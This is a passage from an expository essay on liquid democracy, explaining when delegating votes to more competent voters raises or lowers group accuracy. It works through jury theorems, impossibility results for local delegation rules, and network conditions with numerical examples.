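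Delegation can help more in the group of nine where Dora's accuracy is 0.8, Gita's is 0.7 and everyone else's is 0.6. If Ann and Bob delegate to Dora and all the others vote, Dora has three votes and the group's accuracy is about 0.825, compared with 0.801 for direct voting.

Uninformed voters can help a good deal by delegating. In another example from Dhillon and colleagues, four experts have competences of 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and the other members of the group can only guess. They give the experts weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, which requires three guessers to delegate. But weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same winners and require only one. If one guesser votes alongside the four experts, the group is right 77 percent of the time. If the guesser delegates to the best expert instead, accuracy rises to 82 percent, because a random guess no longer breaks ties among the experts.

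A very large weight is justified only if the super-voter is extraordinarily competent or the other voters are very weak. To deserve *k* times the weight of a voter with competence *c*, a super-voter must have odds of (*c*/(1 − *c*))ᵏ of being right. If the other voters have a competence of 0.6, a super-voter needs a competence of 98 percent to deserve ten votes. To deserve a hundred, the super-voter needs odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, which no human judgement on a disputed question could reach. If the other voters are at 0.51, a competence of 98 percent is enough to deserve a hundred votes. Upward delegation makes the largest weight grow with the electorate, even though a larger electorate does not increase the weight that competence justifies.

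A weight that competence does not justify may still be harmless. Suppose one guru has a share *s* of the votes, and a large crowd with an average competence of *c* casts the rest, one vote each. If the guru is wrong, the correct option gets close to *c*(1 − *s*) of all votes. This is still a majority as long as

*s* < 1 − 1/(2*c*).

A large crowd corrects the guru's mistakes and is almost always right if the guru's share of the vote stays below a limit, which is 17 percent at *c* = 0.6, 9 percent at 0.55 and 2 percent at 0.51. Once the share exceeds that limit, the guru decides nearly every result, and group accuracy drops to the guru's own competence.

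When the crowd's competence *c* is below one half, a super-voter can make the group more accurate. The crowd alone would almost certainly be wrong, but the correct option wins if the super-voter supports it and holds a share of the votes larger than (½ − *c*)/(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.48, that share is about 4 percent, so a super-voter with a competence of 0.7 and 5 percent of the votes would raise the group's accuracy from nearly zero to 0.7.

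*Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) shows a similar contrast in a small delegation graph with three gurus. One of them is right 90 percent of the time and has more weight than the other two combined, so she decides the outcome. When the other two are right only 40 percent of the time, the group is more accurate with her in control. When they are better judges, reducing her weight until they can outvote her raises the group's accuracy from 90 percent to about 92.8 percent.

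### When delegators misjudge an expert

Nobody in a real vote knows these competences exactly. In the group of five, suppose everyone believes both experts have a competence of 0.9, but one actually has 0.7. Direct voting then has an accuracy of 0.816 instead of 0.877. If one person delegates to the overrated expert, accuracy is 0.786 instead of 0.918, so the delegation lowers accuracy when it was expected to raise it. If all three delegate to her, accuracy is 0.700 instead of 0.900. The weights chosen as optimal for the believed competences still give 0.850, because the overrated expert cannot win without support from someone else.

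Among the 105 voters, the same kind of error reduces accuracy more. If the five gurus turn out to have a competence of 0.6, like the average voter, their group is right 68 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for direct voting.

Estimating competence numerically doesn't remove the problem. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who apply the log-odds formula to their own estimates of each expert's competence, since the true values are unknown. The formula is very sensitive near certainty, so mistaking a competence of 0.9 for 0.99 more than doubles the expert's weight, from 5.4 to 11.3 times that of a voter at 0.6. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies weights based on competences estimated from past data. Such data are easier to get for repeated forecasts than for political decisions, where people may never agree on which option was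 correct.

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) offers a way to estimate voters' competence without knowing the right answers, which it compares to marking a true-false exam without an answer key. If most people are right more often than not and vote independently, a better judge will agree with the majority more often. The optimal weight is then roughly proportional to the rate of agreement minus one half. Agreement with the weighted majority is of little use for judging a super-voter who controls the result, because that voter agrees with it every time. The method needs a record of how people vote when each has one vote, and delegators leave no such record.

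### When voters make the same mistakes

The case against concentration has so far relied on direct voters who err independently. If every two of *N* voters have a correlation of *ρ* between their being right, the variance of the number of correct votes becomes *Nc*(1 − *c*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), and the effective number of votes is

*n*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this formula to groups of AI language models, but the formula holds for any group of equally competent voters. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.1, 105 direct voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about ten.

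Correlation between voters can make the five gurus more accurate than direct voting, because concentrating votes loses less information when those votes largely repeat one another. With a correlation of 0.1 between all voters, direct voting at a competence of 0.6 has an accuracy of about 0.73 instead of 0.98. The five gurus at 0.7 lose much less accuracy, falling to about 0.80 if their votes are just as correlated. On this approximation, the gurus do better once the correlation exceeds about 0.04.

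A single correlation figure can be badly misleading, though, because accuracy also depends on where the correlation comes from. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem of Owen's and illustrate it with an example of Feld's, a large group in which everyone has a competence of 0.6. Each voter copies one opinion leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise judges independently. When the leader is wrong, only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent of the votes are right and the majority is wrong, so the group is right only as often as the leader, 60 percent of the time. The correlation between any two followers is 0.2², or 0.04, for which the formula for *n*ₑ would give about 25 independent votes and an accuracy near 85 percent. The normal curve behind that estimate fits badly here because the share of correct votes is almost always close to either 48 or 68 percent.

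*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates an opinion leader's influence into covariances and correlations so that results from one kind of model can be used in others. But Feld's example suggests that studies should report the size of the largest common influence as well as the average correlation.

A guru with 20 percent of the votes has the same effect as the leader in Feld's example. The delegation graph shows the guru's influence, but nobody sees how many direct voters have taken their opinion from the same person. If 105 direct voters each follow one of five newspapers, with 21 voters per newspaper, and each newspaper is right 70 percent of the time, direct voting has an accuracy of 0.84. Delegation to five gurus has the same accuracy, so delegating to the newspapers' editors would not reduce it.

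For groups like this, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating each bloc of correlated voters as a single voter, weighted by how often the bloc is right. A bloc that copies one person then gets that person's log-odds as its weight, whatever its size. Grofman and colleagues describe a similar discount for a bloc whose members only sometimes copy a leader. With a competence of 0.6 and a copying probability of 0.2, each additional identical vote provides about two-thirds as much evidence as an independent one. As the copying probability approaches 1, the evidence from each additional vote falls to zero. Delegated votes are at this extreme, but weighted majority still counts each one in full.

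A public report released after people have delegated can also make votes dependent, by misleading many gurus at once. Gilbert and colleagues show that delegating to whoever is best on average can then leave a group worse off than direct voting. Large groups can sometimes be accurate even when votes are dependent. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a jury theorem that Ladha proved in 1992 for jurors who are not independent. Gilbert and colleagues cite a later result by Pivato, under which large groups become almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters becomes small enough.

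Delegated votes fit into the same framework, since two votes with the same guru have a correlation of 1. If gurus are independent and equally competent, the average correlation between two votes drawn at random with replacement equals 1/*n*ₑ. If one guru keeps a fixed share *s* of the votes, this average stays at or above *s*², however large the electorate becomes.

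## Why local delegation cannot guarantee better decisions

Whether a delegation helps depends on facts that individual voters rarely know, such as how many others delegate to the same person and how close the vote will be. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia prove in *Liquid Democracy* that if voters look only at their own acquaintances when deciding whether to delegate, any rule that helps some groups also seriously harms some large ones.

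### What a local rule can use

In the *Liquid Democracy* model, a voter's neighbours are the people that voter knows of. Voter *i* approves neighbour *j* if *pⱼ* > *pᵢ* + α, where *p* is a voter's competence and α is a fixed margin, and may delegate only to approved neighbours. The paper's 2021 journal version gives an example with a margin of 0.15. Alice has a competence of 0.6 and knows Bob (0.8), Carla (0.9), Dean (0.5) and Evelyn (0.7). She approves Bob and Carla, but not Evelyn, whose competence is only 0.1 higher than hers.

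Under a local delegation rule, a voter's chance of delegating to each neighbour depends only on who the neighbours are and which of them the voter approves. "Delegate to a random approved neighbour" and "delegate only if you approve fewer than half of your neighbours" are both local rules. "Delegate to an approved neighbour who will not delegate in turn" is not local, because the voter would need to know what the neighbours plan to do.

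The gain of a rule in a particular group is the group's accuracy under the rule minus its accuracy under direct voting. A group here means a network together with everyone's competence. Kahng and colleagues ask for two things:

- **Positive gain:** there are a number γ > 0 and a size *n*₀ such that, for every *n* ≥ *n*₀, some group of *n* voters has a gain of at least γ.
- **Do no harm:** for every ε > 0 there is a size *n*₁ such that every group of *n* ≥ *n*₁ voters has a gain of at least −ε.

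Positive gain requires only one favourable group at each large size, but the same minimum gain γ must hold at all these sizes, so a gain that shrinks to zero as groups grow does not count. Do no harm covers every network and every set of competences, and a single *n*₁ must work for all of them. It does not limit losses in groups smaller than *n*₁.

Direct voting does no harm, but it has no positive gain. Delegation can easily achieve positive gain. Suppose half the voters have a competence of 0.4, the other half have 0.6, and each weaker voter knows a different stronger voter. Direct voting is right about half the time. If each weaker voter delegates to the stronger voter they know, accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows.

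No local rule satisfies both requirements, whatever the margin α. This theorem holds even though the model favours delegation: voters never delegate to someone less competent, and every delegation raises the expected number of correct votes. These assumptions would weaken a theorem in favour of delegation, but here they show that delegation can still do harm when nobody misjudges a delegate. Letting voters rank their approved neighbours by competence would not help, because in the proof those neighbours are all equally competent.

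### The proof

Suppose a local rule has positive gain. It must then differ from direct voting, so in some network a voter delegates with a probability ρ above zero. Say this voter has *m* neighbours and approves *k* of them. Because the rule is local, other voters with the same *m* and *k* also delegate with probability ρ, whatever the rest of their network looks like.

Kahng and colleagues build a network in which many voters see this pattern. It has *k* centres, each with competence *q*, and many leaves, each of which knows all *k* centres and *m* − *k* other leaves. The leaves are less competent than the centres by more than the margin, so they approve only the centres.

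The network also contains many people with no connections, who always vote directly. Kahng and colleagues set these people's competence so that direct voting succeeds by a narrow margin, but one large enough that chance almost never overturns it.

When the rule applies, a share ρ of the leaves delegate to the centres. If all the centres err, every delegated vote is wrong, including those that the leaves would have cast correctly. The margin is smaller than this loss, so the group errs too. The centres all err with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If δ limits the effect of chance elsewhere in the network, the loss against direct voting is at least

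(1 − *q*)ᵏ(1 − δ)² − δ.

In larger networks δ can be made arbitrarily small, so this bound approaches (1 − *q*)ᵏ. That value does not shrink as the group grows, which violates the "do no harm" condition.

Under one possible rule, anyone who knows five people and approves two of them tosses a coin and, on heads, delegates to one of those two at random. In an example network, two centres have a competence of 0.75, 10,000 leaves have a competence of 0.25, and 90,000 unconnected voters have a competence of 0.5344. A majority is at least 50,002 of the 100,002 votes.

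| Case | Probability | Expected correct votes | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | – | 50,598 | Right |
| Delegation, both centres right | 56.25% | 54,348 | Right |
| Delegation, one centre right | 37.5% | 51,847 | Right |
| Delegation, neither centre right | 6.25% | 49,346 | Wrong |

Delegation raises the expected number of correct votes by 2,500, yet accuracy falls from over 99.9 percent to about 93.7 percent. Only about 5 percent of the electorate delegates, and each centre casts about 2.5 percent of the votes. Delegation can therefore make a close decision less accurate even when votes are far less concentrated than in the star, where one person cast every vote.

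A more cautious rule might let voters delegate only if they approve at least 20 neighbours. The proof then uses 20 centres, and with *q* = 0.6 the bound is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. The actual loss can be much larger, because the proof counts only the case in which all the centres err, which is enough for the theorem. Suppose the leaves have a competence of 0.5 and spread their delegations evenly over the 20 centres. With a sufficiently thin margin, the group errs whenever fewer than ten centres are right, which happens about 13 percent of the time. With 100 centres, the figure is still about 2 percent.

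Requiring more approved neighbours therefore reduces this kind of loss but does not eliminate it. To avoid the theorem's result, a rule must use information from beyond the neighbourhood, as the capped rule that Kahng and colleagues propose in the same paper does.

### One leader, many followers

The theorem compares local rules only with direct voting. *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) adds a second benchmark, in which everyone who can delegate does so to the same person. Its network has one leader, many followers who know only the leader, and partisans who know nobody and whose votes are certain in advance. A follower has the same information however the partisans vote, so a local rule gives followers the same chance *d* of delegating in every case. This is true even if the rule can use the exact competences of the leader and the follower,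 which Caragiannis and Micha allow.

Suppose there are 1,000 followers with a competence of 0.5 and a leader with 0.6, and the partisans are split so that the correct option needs the votes of the leader and every follower to win. If every follower delegates to the leader, the correct option wins 60 percent of the time. If *d* is below one half, hundreds of followers cast their own votes and at least one of them is practically certain to err, so the correct option almost never wins.

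If the partisans are split differently, the correct option needs only 450 of the 1,001 votes, and direct voting succeeds more than 99.9 percent of the time. If *d* is one half or more, at most about 500 followers still vote directly, and about half of them are right. These votes are too few to win without the leader, so accuracy falls to the leader's 60 percent.

Whatever the value of *d*, one of the two cases leaves the rule roughly 40 percentage points or more behind the better benchmark. In general, the shortfall can come arbitrarily close to ½ − α, or exceed it. The journal version of *Liquid Democracy* summarises this as delegation being much worse than either direct democracy or a dictatorship, but the theorem does not show that delegation is worse than both at once. Direct voting does just as badly as the rule in the first case, and a dictatorship of the leader does no better than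 the rule in the second. The problem is that followers cannot tell whether direct voting or a dictatorship suits their group.

### When a worse judge is the better delegate

Caragiannis and Micha also object to the assumption that people delegate only to better judges. They interpret a competence of 0.1 as 90 percent confidence in the wrong answer, so a voter at that level would regard a neighbour with 0.7 as badly misinformed. They therefore amend the model so that voters with a competence below 0.5 may delegate only to even less competent people.

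They also argue that "delegate to a better judge" can be bad advice. In one example, A has a competence of 1, B 0.5, C 0.7, D 0.6 and E 0.5. D can delegate to B or C, and E can delegate to C.

| Delegations | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| E to C | 79.0% |
| D to C | 77.5% |
| D and E to C | 70.0% |
| D to B | 67.5% |
| D to B and E to C | 85.0% |

Delegating only to better judges always lowers accuracy here. In the best plan, E delegates to C, and D delegates to B, who is a worse judge than D. B and C then have two votes each, and since A is always right, the group succeeds if either B or C is right. But if E does not delegate to C, D delegating to B gives the worst result in the table.

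This qualifies the claim that the upward assumption strengthens the theorem of Kahng and colleagues. Their theorem covers only rules under which people delegate to better judges, which is not always the best choice. The proof does not settle whether a local rule that sometimes sends votes to worse judges could do better, but it is hard to see how one would when D's best choice depends on what E does.

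The effect can also be large in bigger groups. Suppose 100 voters are always wrong and 101 others form a star, where the centre has a competence of 0.98 and each leaf has a competence of 0.99. Direct voting succeeds only if all 101 are right, which happens 36 percent of the time. If all the leaves delegate to the slightly less competent centre, the group is right 98 percent of the time.

### Finding the best delegations

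A coordinator who knew the whole network and everyone's competence could in principle avoid the mistakes of a local rule, but the calculation may be too hard. Caragiannis and Micha prove that finding the delegations with the highest group accuracy is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Even coming within 1/16 of the highest accuracy is NP-hard.

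The proof turns a logical formula into a network in which one isolated voter is always right and everyone else guesses. If the delegations divide the guessers' votes into two equal blocs, the isolated voter breaks any tie between them, so the group is right whenever at least one bloc is, which gives an accuracy of 3/4. Any other division gives at most 11/16. The network is built so that an equal division is possible exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Anyone who could tell whether the best accuracy was 3/4 or at most 11/16 could therefore tell whether such an assignment exists.

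Choosing the delegations is the hard part. Once these are known, Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2021), in *When Can Liquid Democracy Unveil the Truth?*, compute the group's accuracy in about *n*² steps by considering one guru at a time. They also strengthen the hardness result by showing that, if some voters have a competence below one half, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible accuracy unless P = NP. That would mean every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

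The networks in that proof are poorly connected and contain misinformed voters. If everyone's competence is at least one half, direct voting always reaches at least half of the best accuracy, but this guarantee is weak because it follows from direct voting being right at least half the time. However, Becker and colleagues ran simulations in which simple methods, including some that need no central coordinator, beat direct voting on a large class of networks. They expect most problems that combine networks with probabilities to be hard, and do not count the hardness heavily against delegative voting.

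### How much the defence answers

In *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, Butterworth and Booth reply to Caragiannis and Micha by arguing that people delegate to those they trust, usually before they know the question, so an uninformed voter need not look for someone who shares a mistaken hunch. They estimate that about 90 percent of delegations are set in advance and 99 percent fall outside the amended model. But they extrapolate these figures from Pirate Party records that do not separate standing delegations from those made for a single issue.

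The point about trust is convincing without the figures, but it is an objection only to the amendment for voters whose competence is below one half. The theorem about leaders and followers still holds, because its proof also works when the leader is the better judge, as in the example with competences of 0.6 and 0.5.

Butterworth and Booth dismiss networks in which delegating to a less competent voter improves the group's decision. They rely on limits on weight and on the jury theorem, which assumes that voters make mistakes independently. Gilbert and colleagues describe a large group without super-voters in which that assumption fails. Before the vote, a public report is released that is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Half the voters have a competence of 0.6 in either case. The other half are always right if the report is accurate but right only 30 percent of the time if it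 is misleading, so this second group has a higher average competence, at 0.65. When the report is misleading, only 45 percent of all votes are correct, so direct voting succeeds about half the time. If each voter in the second group delegates to a different voter in the first, accuracy approaches 1, even though every delegation goes to someone with a lower average competence. No guru has more than two votes, so a limit on weight would not have revealed the problem with direct voting.

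Butterworth and Booth also suggest that the star with 100 voters who are always wrong has a mirror image, and that the two would cancel out if they were equally common. But delegating to a better judge does harm in both. In the mirror image, 100 voters outside the star are always right, while the leaves have a competence of 0.01 and the centre 0.02. Direct voting is right 64 percent of the time, because one correct vote from the star is enough for a majority. If the leaves delegate to the centre, accuracy falls to 2 percent.

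Their answer to the hardness result is much stronger. A voting system only needs to do better than the system it replaces, and the difficulty of finding the best possible delegations does not show that ordinary delegations fall below that standard.

The reply addresses Caragiannis and Micha's argument but does not refute the theorem of Kahng and colleagues. Limits on weight also require someone to track weights across the whole system, so a scheme that includes them is no longer local. Caragiannis and Micha attribute the problem to the combination of weighted majority and uncoordinated delegation, so defending delegation with central limits largely means accepting their argument.

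### What a worst case says about ordinary groups

The theorem shows that no local delegation rule can sometimes help large groups without ever leaving one noticeably worse off. It does not establish how often such a rule does harm. The journal version of *Liquid Democracy* leaves open whether delegation beats direct voting on average over random networks and competences.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) discusses the theorem alongside other results and suggests that liquid democracy "may be epistemically inferior" to both direct and representative democracy. The theorem alone cannot support this, because it would hold even if only one network in a million were harmful, and it does not compare liquid democracy with elected representatives.

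The proof is more useful as a guide to when a group is at risk. Suppose direct voting would give the correct option a share ½ + *s* of the votes. A share *D* of the voters delegate to a few people, and these delegators would have been right with probability *c*. If all their delegates err, the correct option loses a share *Dc*, so the result is in danger when

*Dc* > *s*.

In the network with two centres, *Dc* was about 1.25 percentage points and *s* was only 0.6 points. If everyone in a large group has the same competence, the condition reduces to the limit already given for a single guru's share, which is about 17 percent when competence is 0.6. An organisation can calculate *D* from its delegation graph. The margin *s* is harder to estimate, because past results show the winning option's lead, and that option may have been wrong.

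Both requirements concern large groups, so a committee of 30 could lose accuracy under a rule that does no harm in the limit, or gain accuracy under a rule that fails that requirement.

The shape of the network may matter most. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of local delegation to networks in which some people have far more connections than others, and identifies local rules that work on several kinds of network with more evenly spread connections. A club whose members each know a few dozen others may resemble these more even networks, while an electorate in which everyone knows the same few public figures looks much more like the network in the proof.

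## When delegation improves decisions in large groups

The impossibility theorem concerns worst-case networks, whereas Halpern and colleagues study typical large groups. They draw each voter's competence independently from one probability distribution. Voters then delegate at random, with probabilities that may depend on competence. The model has no social network, so any voter can delegate to any other.

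They also change the two requirements. The "do no harm" requirement now means that, for any fixed distribution of competence, the probability of losing more than a given amount of accuracy shrinks to zero as the group grows. Harmful groups may still exist if they are rare. The "positive gain" requirement becomes stricter, because the gain must approach 1 for at least one distribution, which means direct voting is almost always wrong and delegation is almost always right.

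### Small shares and a real rise in competence

Let *μ* be the average competence of all voters. Let *μ*′ be the average after delegation, which counts each guru's competence once for every vote they cast. The central lemma of Halpern and colleagues states that delegation does no harm if two things hold with probability approaching 1 as the number of voters *n* grows:

- **Weight:** the largest weight *M* is a vanishing share of all votes, so *M*/*n* approaches zero.
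- **Competence:** *μ*′ is at least *μ* + *r*, where *r* is a fixed positive number.

The proof considers two cases. If *μ* is at or below ½ − *r*/2, direct voting in a large group is almost always wrong, so delegation has almost nothing to lose. If *μ* is above ½ − *r*/2, the competence condition puts *μ*′ above ½ + *r*/2. Chebyshev's inequality, applied as before to the weighted votes, then limits the chance of a wrong decision to

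(*M*/*n*) / *r*².

This goes to zero because *M*/*n* goes to zero and *r* stays fixed. Positive gain also requires a distribution for which *μ* is below one half and *μ*′ is above it, both by a fixed amount.

The bound is conservative. If delegation raises average competence by ten percentage points, it guarantees an error rate under 5 percent only when the largest share is below 0.05 percent. Gilbert and colleagues get a tighter bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which in the same situation limits the error rate to e^(−*r*²*n*ₑ/2), where *n*ₑ is the effective number of votes. With a ten-point rise, 600 effective votes are enough for an error rate of 5 percent.

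Small shares alone are not enough to keep group decisions accurate. If a million voters each have a competence of 0.502, direct voting is right more than 99.99 percent of the time, because chance rarely overturns the correct option's small expected lead. If 1,000 gurus with the same competence cast 1,000 votes each instead, accuracy falls to about 55 percent, even though no guru has more than 0.1 percent of the votes. Raising the gurus' competence to 0.552 brings accuracy back above 99.9 percent.

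In the two-centre network from the proof of the impossibility theorem, by contrast, delegation raises average competence, but each centre holds a fixed share of the votes however large the network grows.

### Three ways of choosing a delegate

Halpern and colleagues prove that three delegation rules meet both conditions for every continuous distribution of competence, one where exact ties have probability zero. In the journal version, Berinsky and colleagues present these rules as descriptions of how people might behave. Voters do not need to know anyone's competence, as long as more competent voters are more likely to vote directly or to receive delegations.

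Under upward delegation, where everyone delegates with probability *p* and only to better judges, the urn process described earlier keeps the largest weight below *n*^δ for some δ smaller than 1. The competence condition also holds. A fixed share of voters have competence below some level *a*, another fixed share have competence above a higher level *b*, and a fixed fraction of the first group delegates to the second. These delegations raise average competence, and no other delegation lowers it because votes never move to a worse judge.

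Under confidence-based delegation, less competent voters delegate more often, but they choose their delegates at random. This keeps the largest weight held by any voter to order log *n* in a group of *n* voters. Average competence rises even though nobody can recognise a good delegate, because the people who still vote are more competent than average.

This depends on voters judging their own competence correctly. Suppose competence is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of delegating falls steadily from 90 percent for the weakest voter to 10 percent for the strongest. The gurus then have an average competence of 0.653, compared with 0.6 for all voters. If the weakest voters are the most confident, so that the chance of delegating rises from 10 percent for the weakest to 90 percent for the strongest, the gurus' average is only 0.547. In a large electorate with an average of 0.54,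 which would almost always decide correctly without delegation, the same overconfidence would bring the average below one half and make the majority almost always wrong.

In general continuous delegation, everyone delegates with the same probability and has the mild preference for better judges described earlier, so the largest weight is again of order log *n*. The competence condition is harder to prove here, because someone who has collected many votes may pass them all to a poor judge. Halpern and colleagues address this with the bound on weight. No single bad choice can move more than about log *n* votes, so in a large group the bad choices average out. The last delegator in each chain chooses among the gurus and, on average, picks one who is better than the typical voter.

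The three rules differ in how much they help. In the next table, competence is spread evenly over a range 0.4 wide, and half of all voters delegate. The confidence-based rule uses the chances just given, from 90 down to 10 percent. Under the general rule, the chance of being chosen rises steadily with competence, and the best voter is three times as likely to be chosen as the worst. The last column gives the lowest average competence at which a very large group still decides correctly, found by shifting the whole range downwards.

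| Rule | Average behind the votes, if voters average 0.6 | Bound on the largest weight | Lowest average that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 0.600 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Upward | 0.667 | *n*^δ, with δ < 1 | 0.433 |
| Confidence-based | 0.653 | order log *n* | 0.447 |
| General continuous | 0.617 | order log *n* | 0.483 |

In a very large group, delegation improves decisions only when voters' average competence lies between the value in the last column and one half. For the general rule, that range is less than two percentage points wide. Above one half, direct voting is already almost certain to succeed, and the theorems show only that delegation preserves this near-certainty.

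Even a group of 10,000 can be too small to benefit from delegation. With *p* = 0.9, upward delegation raises average competence in the table's example from 0.6 to 0.764, but the most competent voter in a group of that size can expect 41 percent of the votes. When a guru with that share errs, 85 percent of the remaining votes would have to be right for the group to decide correctly, and on average only 74 percent are. The group is therefore right not much more than 80 percent of the time, while direct voting almost never fails. The other gurus begin to correct the top guru's mistakes once that share falls below about 33 percent, which takes roughly 100,000 voters.

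### A lone expert

Berinsky and colleagues write that they draw competences from one distribution "mainly for ease of exposition", but the assumption also prevents any voter from remaining far more competent than everyone else as the electorate grows. If one voter in a thousand exceeds some level of competence, an electorate of a million contains about a thousand such voters. The star network, with its single standout voter, therefore could not arise this way at large sizes.

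Suppose each voter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an expert. Experts vote correctly with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.6. Half of the ordinary voters delegate, each to a random expert. Among 100,000 voters, there are about 100 experts with roughly 500 votes each, and the group is almost certain to be right. Among 1,000 voters, there is a 37 percent chance of exactly one expert. In that case, the expert casts about half of all votes and the group is right 80 percent of the time, although direct voting would be right nearly every time.

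Making the group larger solves the problem only if the share of experts stays the same. If experts become rarer as the electorate grows, so that groups of any size have one on average, 37 percent of groups still lose 20 percentage points of accuracy. This is consistent with the theorems, which assume that the distribution stays fixed as the group grows. The group size at which delegation becomes safe may differ between distributions. The theorems are therefore little reassurance to an association with a single specialist in tax law, but much more to a medical society with hundreds of comparable specialists.

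Letting anyone delegate to anyone matters in a similar way, because it rules out the public figures described earlier, who each keep a fixed share of the votes however large the electorate is.

The rules also assume that voters do not react to each other's choices. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) tests what happens when they do, using a simulation in which up to 150 voters arrive one after another and delegates can pass votes on to more popular delegates. When everyone can see who is popular, nearly all chains end at one person. Over 15 runs, that person's share approaches 100 percent and the effective number of delegates falls to about one. When popularity is hidden, about ten effective delegates remain. The result also depends on the order in which voters arrive, since one delegate collects most delegations from the first arrivals onward.

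A simulation of 150 voters cannot show what happens as a group grows without limit, but a share that stayed near 100 percent would violate the weight condition. Halpern and colleagues note that current systems let any voter see the complete delegation graph. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation without central control can be "inherently self-regulatory", which follows if voters spread their choices widely without coordination. Their theorems do not explain why voters would keep doing so once they can see whom everyone else has chosen.

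### Local rules on even networks

Chatterjee and colleagues return to social networks, where people can delegate only to neighbours who are more competent by at least a margin α. They ask which networks keep a local rule from doing harm, without drawing competences from a distribution, and identify two conditions that each help.

Delegation can be harmless in a large group if very few people delegate. If all competences stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, any delegation rule does no harm as long as fewer than *n*^(½−ε) votes are delegated, for some fixed ε above zero. This is because chance already moves the number of correct direct votes by an amount on the order of √*n*. Among a million voters with competences near one half, the standard deviation is about 500 votes. If 100 people delegate and all their votes turn from right to wrong, the result changes only when the correct votes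 under direct voting would have been no more than about 100 above half, which happens at most 8 percent of the time. With 100 million voters and 464 delegators, the figure is below 4 percent. It makes no difference whether the delegated votes all go to one person. The guarantee is of limited use, however, because in a group of one million it allows fewer than 1,000 people to delegate.

The other condition is a limit *w* on any guru's weight. The number of correct votes then rarely differs from its expected value by much more than √(*nw*). With a million voters and a limit of 100 votes per guru, the standard deviation is at most 5,000 votes, or half a percentage point. Every delegation adds at least α to the expected number of correct votes, so once enough people delegate, the expected gain exceeds any likely loss from chance. Halpern and colleagues use the same weight condition, but here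 the argument holds for any network.

Chatterjee and colleagues also strengthen positive gain by requiring a fixed gain in every large group of a given kind when average competence is only slightly below one half and enough people delegate. If the average is 0.48 and each delegation raises competence by at least 0.1, the average rises above one half once more than a fifth of the electorate delegates.

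#### Everyone knows everyone

On a complete network, where everyone knows everyone, Chatterjee and colleagues use a local rule. Each voter counts the neighbours who are better by the margin, delegates to one of them at random if there are at least *j*, and otherwise votes directly. The threshold *j* can be a small fraction of the electorate, but it must grow as the electorate does.

Suppose the threshold is 100 in a group of 10,000. If there is only one expert, nobody delegates, so the expert does not reduce the group's accuracy. If there are 100 experts with a competence of 0.7 and everyone else has a competence of 0.6, the non-experts all delegate and each expert casts about 100 votes. The group is then right more than 99.99 percent of the time, as it would be under direct voting. If the non-experts have a competence of only 0.49, direct voting is right about 6 percent of the time, while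 delegation is still right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

The proof must account for delegated votes that repeat one another. Chatterjee and colleagues sort voters into bands of competence, each as wide as the margin α. Nobody delegates within a band, so a chain of delegations passes through at most about 1/α bands, or ten if the margin is 0.1. Bad luck among the better voters carries over to those who delegate to them, but it can accumulate over only these few steps. As the threshold grows, the bad luck at each step accounts for a smaller share of the votes.

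#### Everyone knows the same number of people

In a random regular network, every voter has the same number of neighbours, chosen at random. A voter's neighbours are a fair sample of the electorate, so the share of them who are better than that voter is roughly the same as the share in the whole electorate. The threshold rule therefore behaves much as it does on the complete network.

Chatterjee and colleagues assign competences before forming this network, so good judges are no better connected than bad ones. This makes the proof easier but probably doesn't describe experts well, who often become widely known because they are good at something.

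#### Nobody knows very many people

Chatterjee and colleagues' third kind of network limits how many neighbours anyone can have. Each step in a chain raises competence by at least α, so no chain has more than 1/α steps. If nobody has more than Δ neighbours, a guru's weight is at most roughly Δ^(1/α). They prove that delegation does no harm if competences stay away from 0 and 1 and Δ is at most *n*^(α/(2+ε)), where ε is again above zero. This holds for any rule that delegates only to approved neighbours, and the rule needs no threshold.

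The theorem's condition is too strict to cover any network that a real organisation is likely to have. In an electorate of a million with a margin of 0.1, it allows each voter at most one neighbour. The limit rises to five with a margin of 0.25 and to 31 with a margin of 0.5. If each person has 30 acquaintances and the margin is 0.1, the electorate would need more than 10²⁹ voters to meet the condition. Real weights would probably stay far below the bound, because it assumes that every acquaintance of every delegate delegates in the same direction.

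#### Why uneven networks fail

Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the failures of local rules to large differences in how many connections voters have. In the network from the impossibility proof, each voter's choice seems reasonable to that voter, but thousands of voters are choosing between the same two people.

Another of their theorems suggests that uneven connections alone do not make delegation harmful. It allows voters any number of neighbours above a minimum of *n*^ε, where *n* is the number of voters and ε is a fixed number above zero. A voter delegates only if at least two-thirds of their neighbours are better by the margin. With ε = ½ and 10,000 voters, everyone needs at least 100 neighbours, and a voter with exactly 100 delegates only if at least 67 of them are better. Under these conditions, delegation does no harm as long as competences stay away from 0 and 1. A few hubs may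 still be connected to everyone, but they cannot be the only candidates. The danger arises when voters have only a few possible delegates and all share the same ones.

Whether real social networks avoid this combination is an open question. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest testing their weight condition on Barabási–Albert networks, a standard model in which newcomers tend to connect to people who already have many connections. In such a network of *n* voters, the best-connected person's number of neighbours grows like √*n*. That is well above the limit in their theorem for networks where everyone has few neighbours, but its share of the electorate shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so delegation might still be safe.

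### A report that arrives after people have delegated

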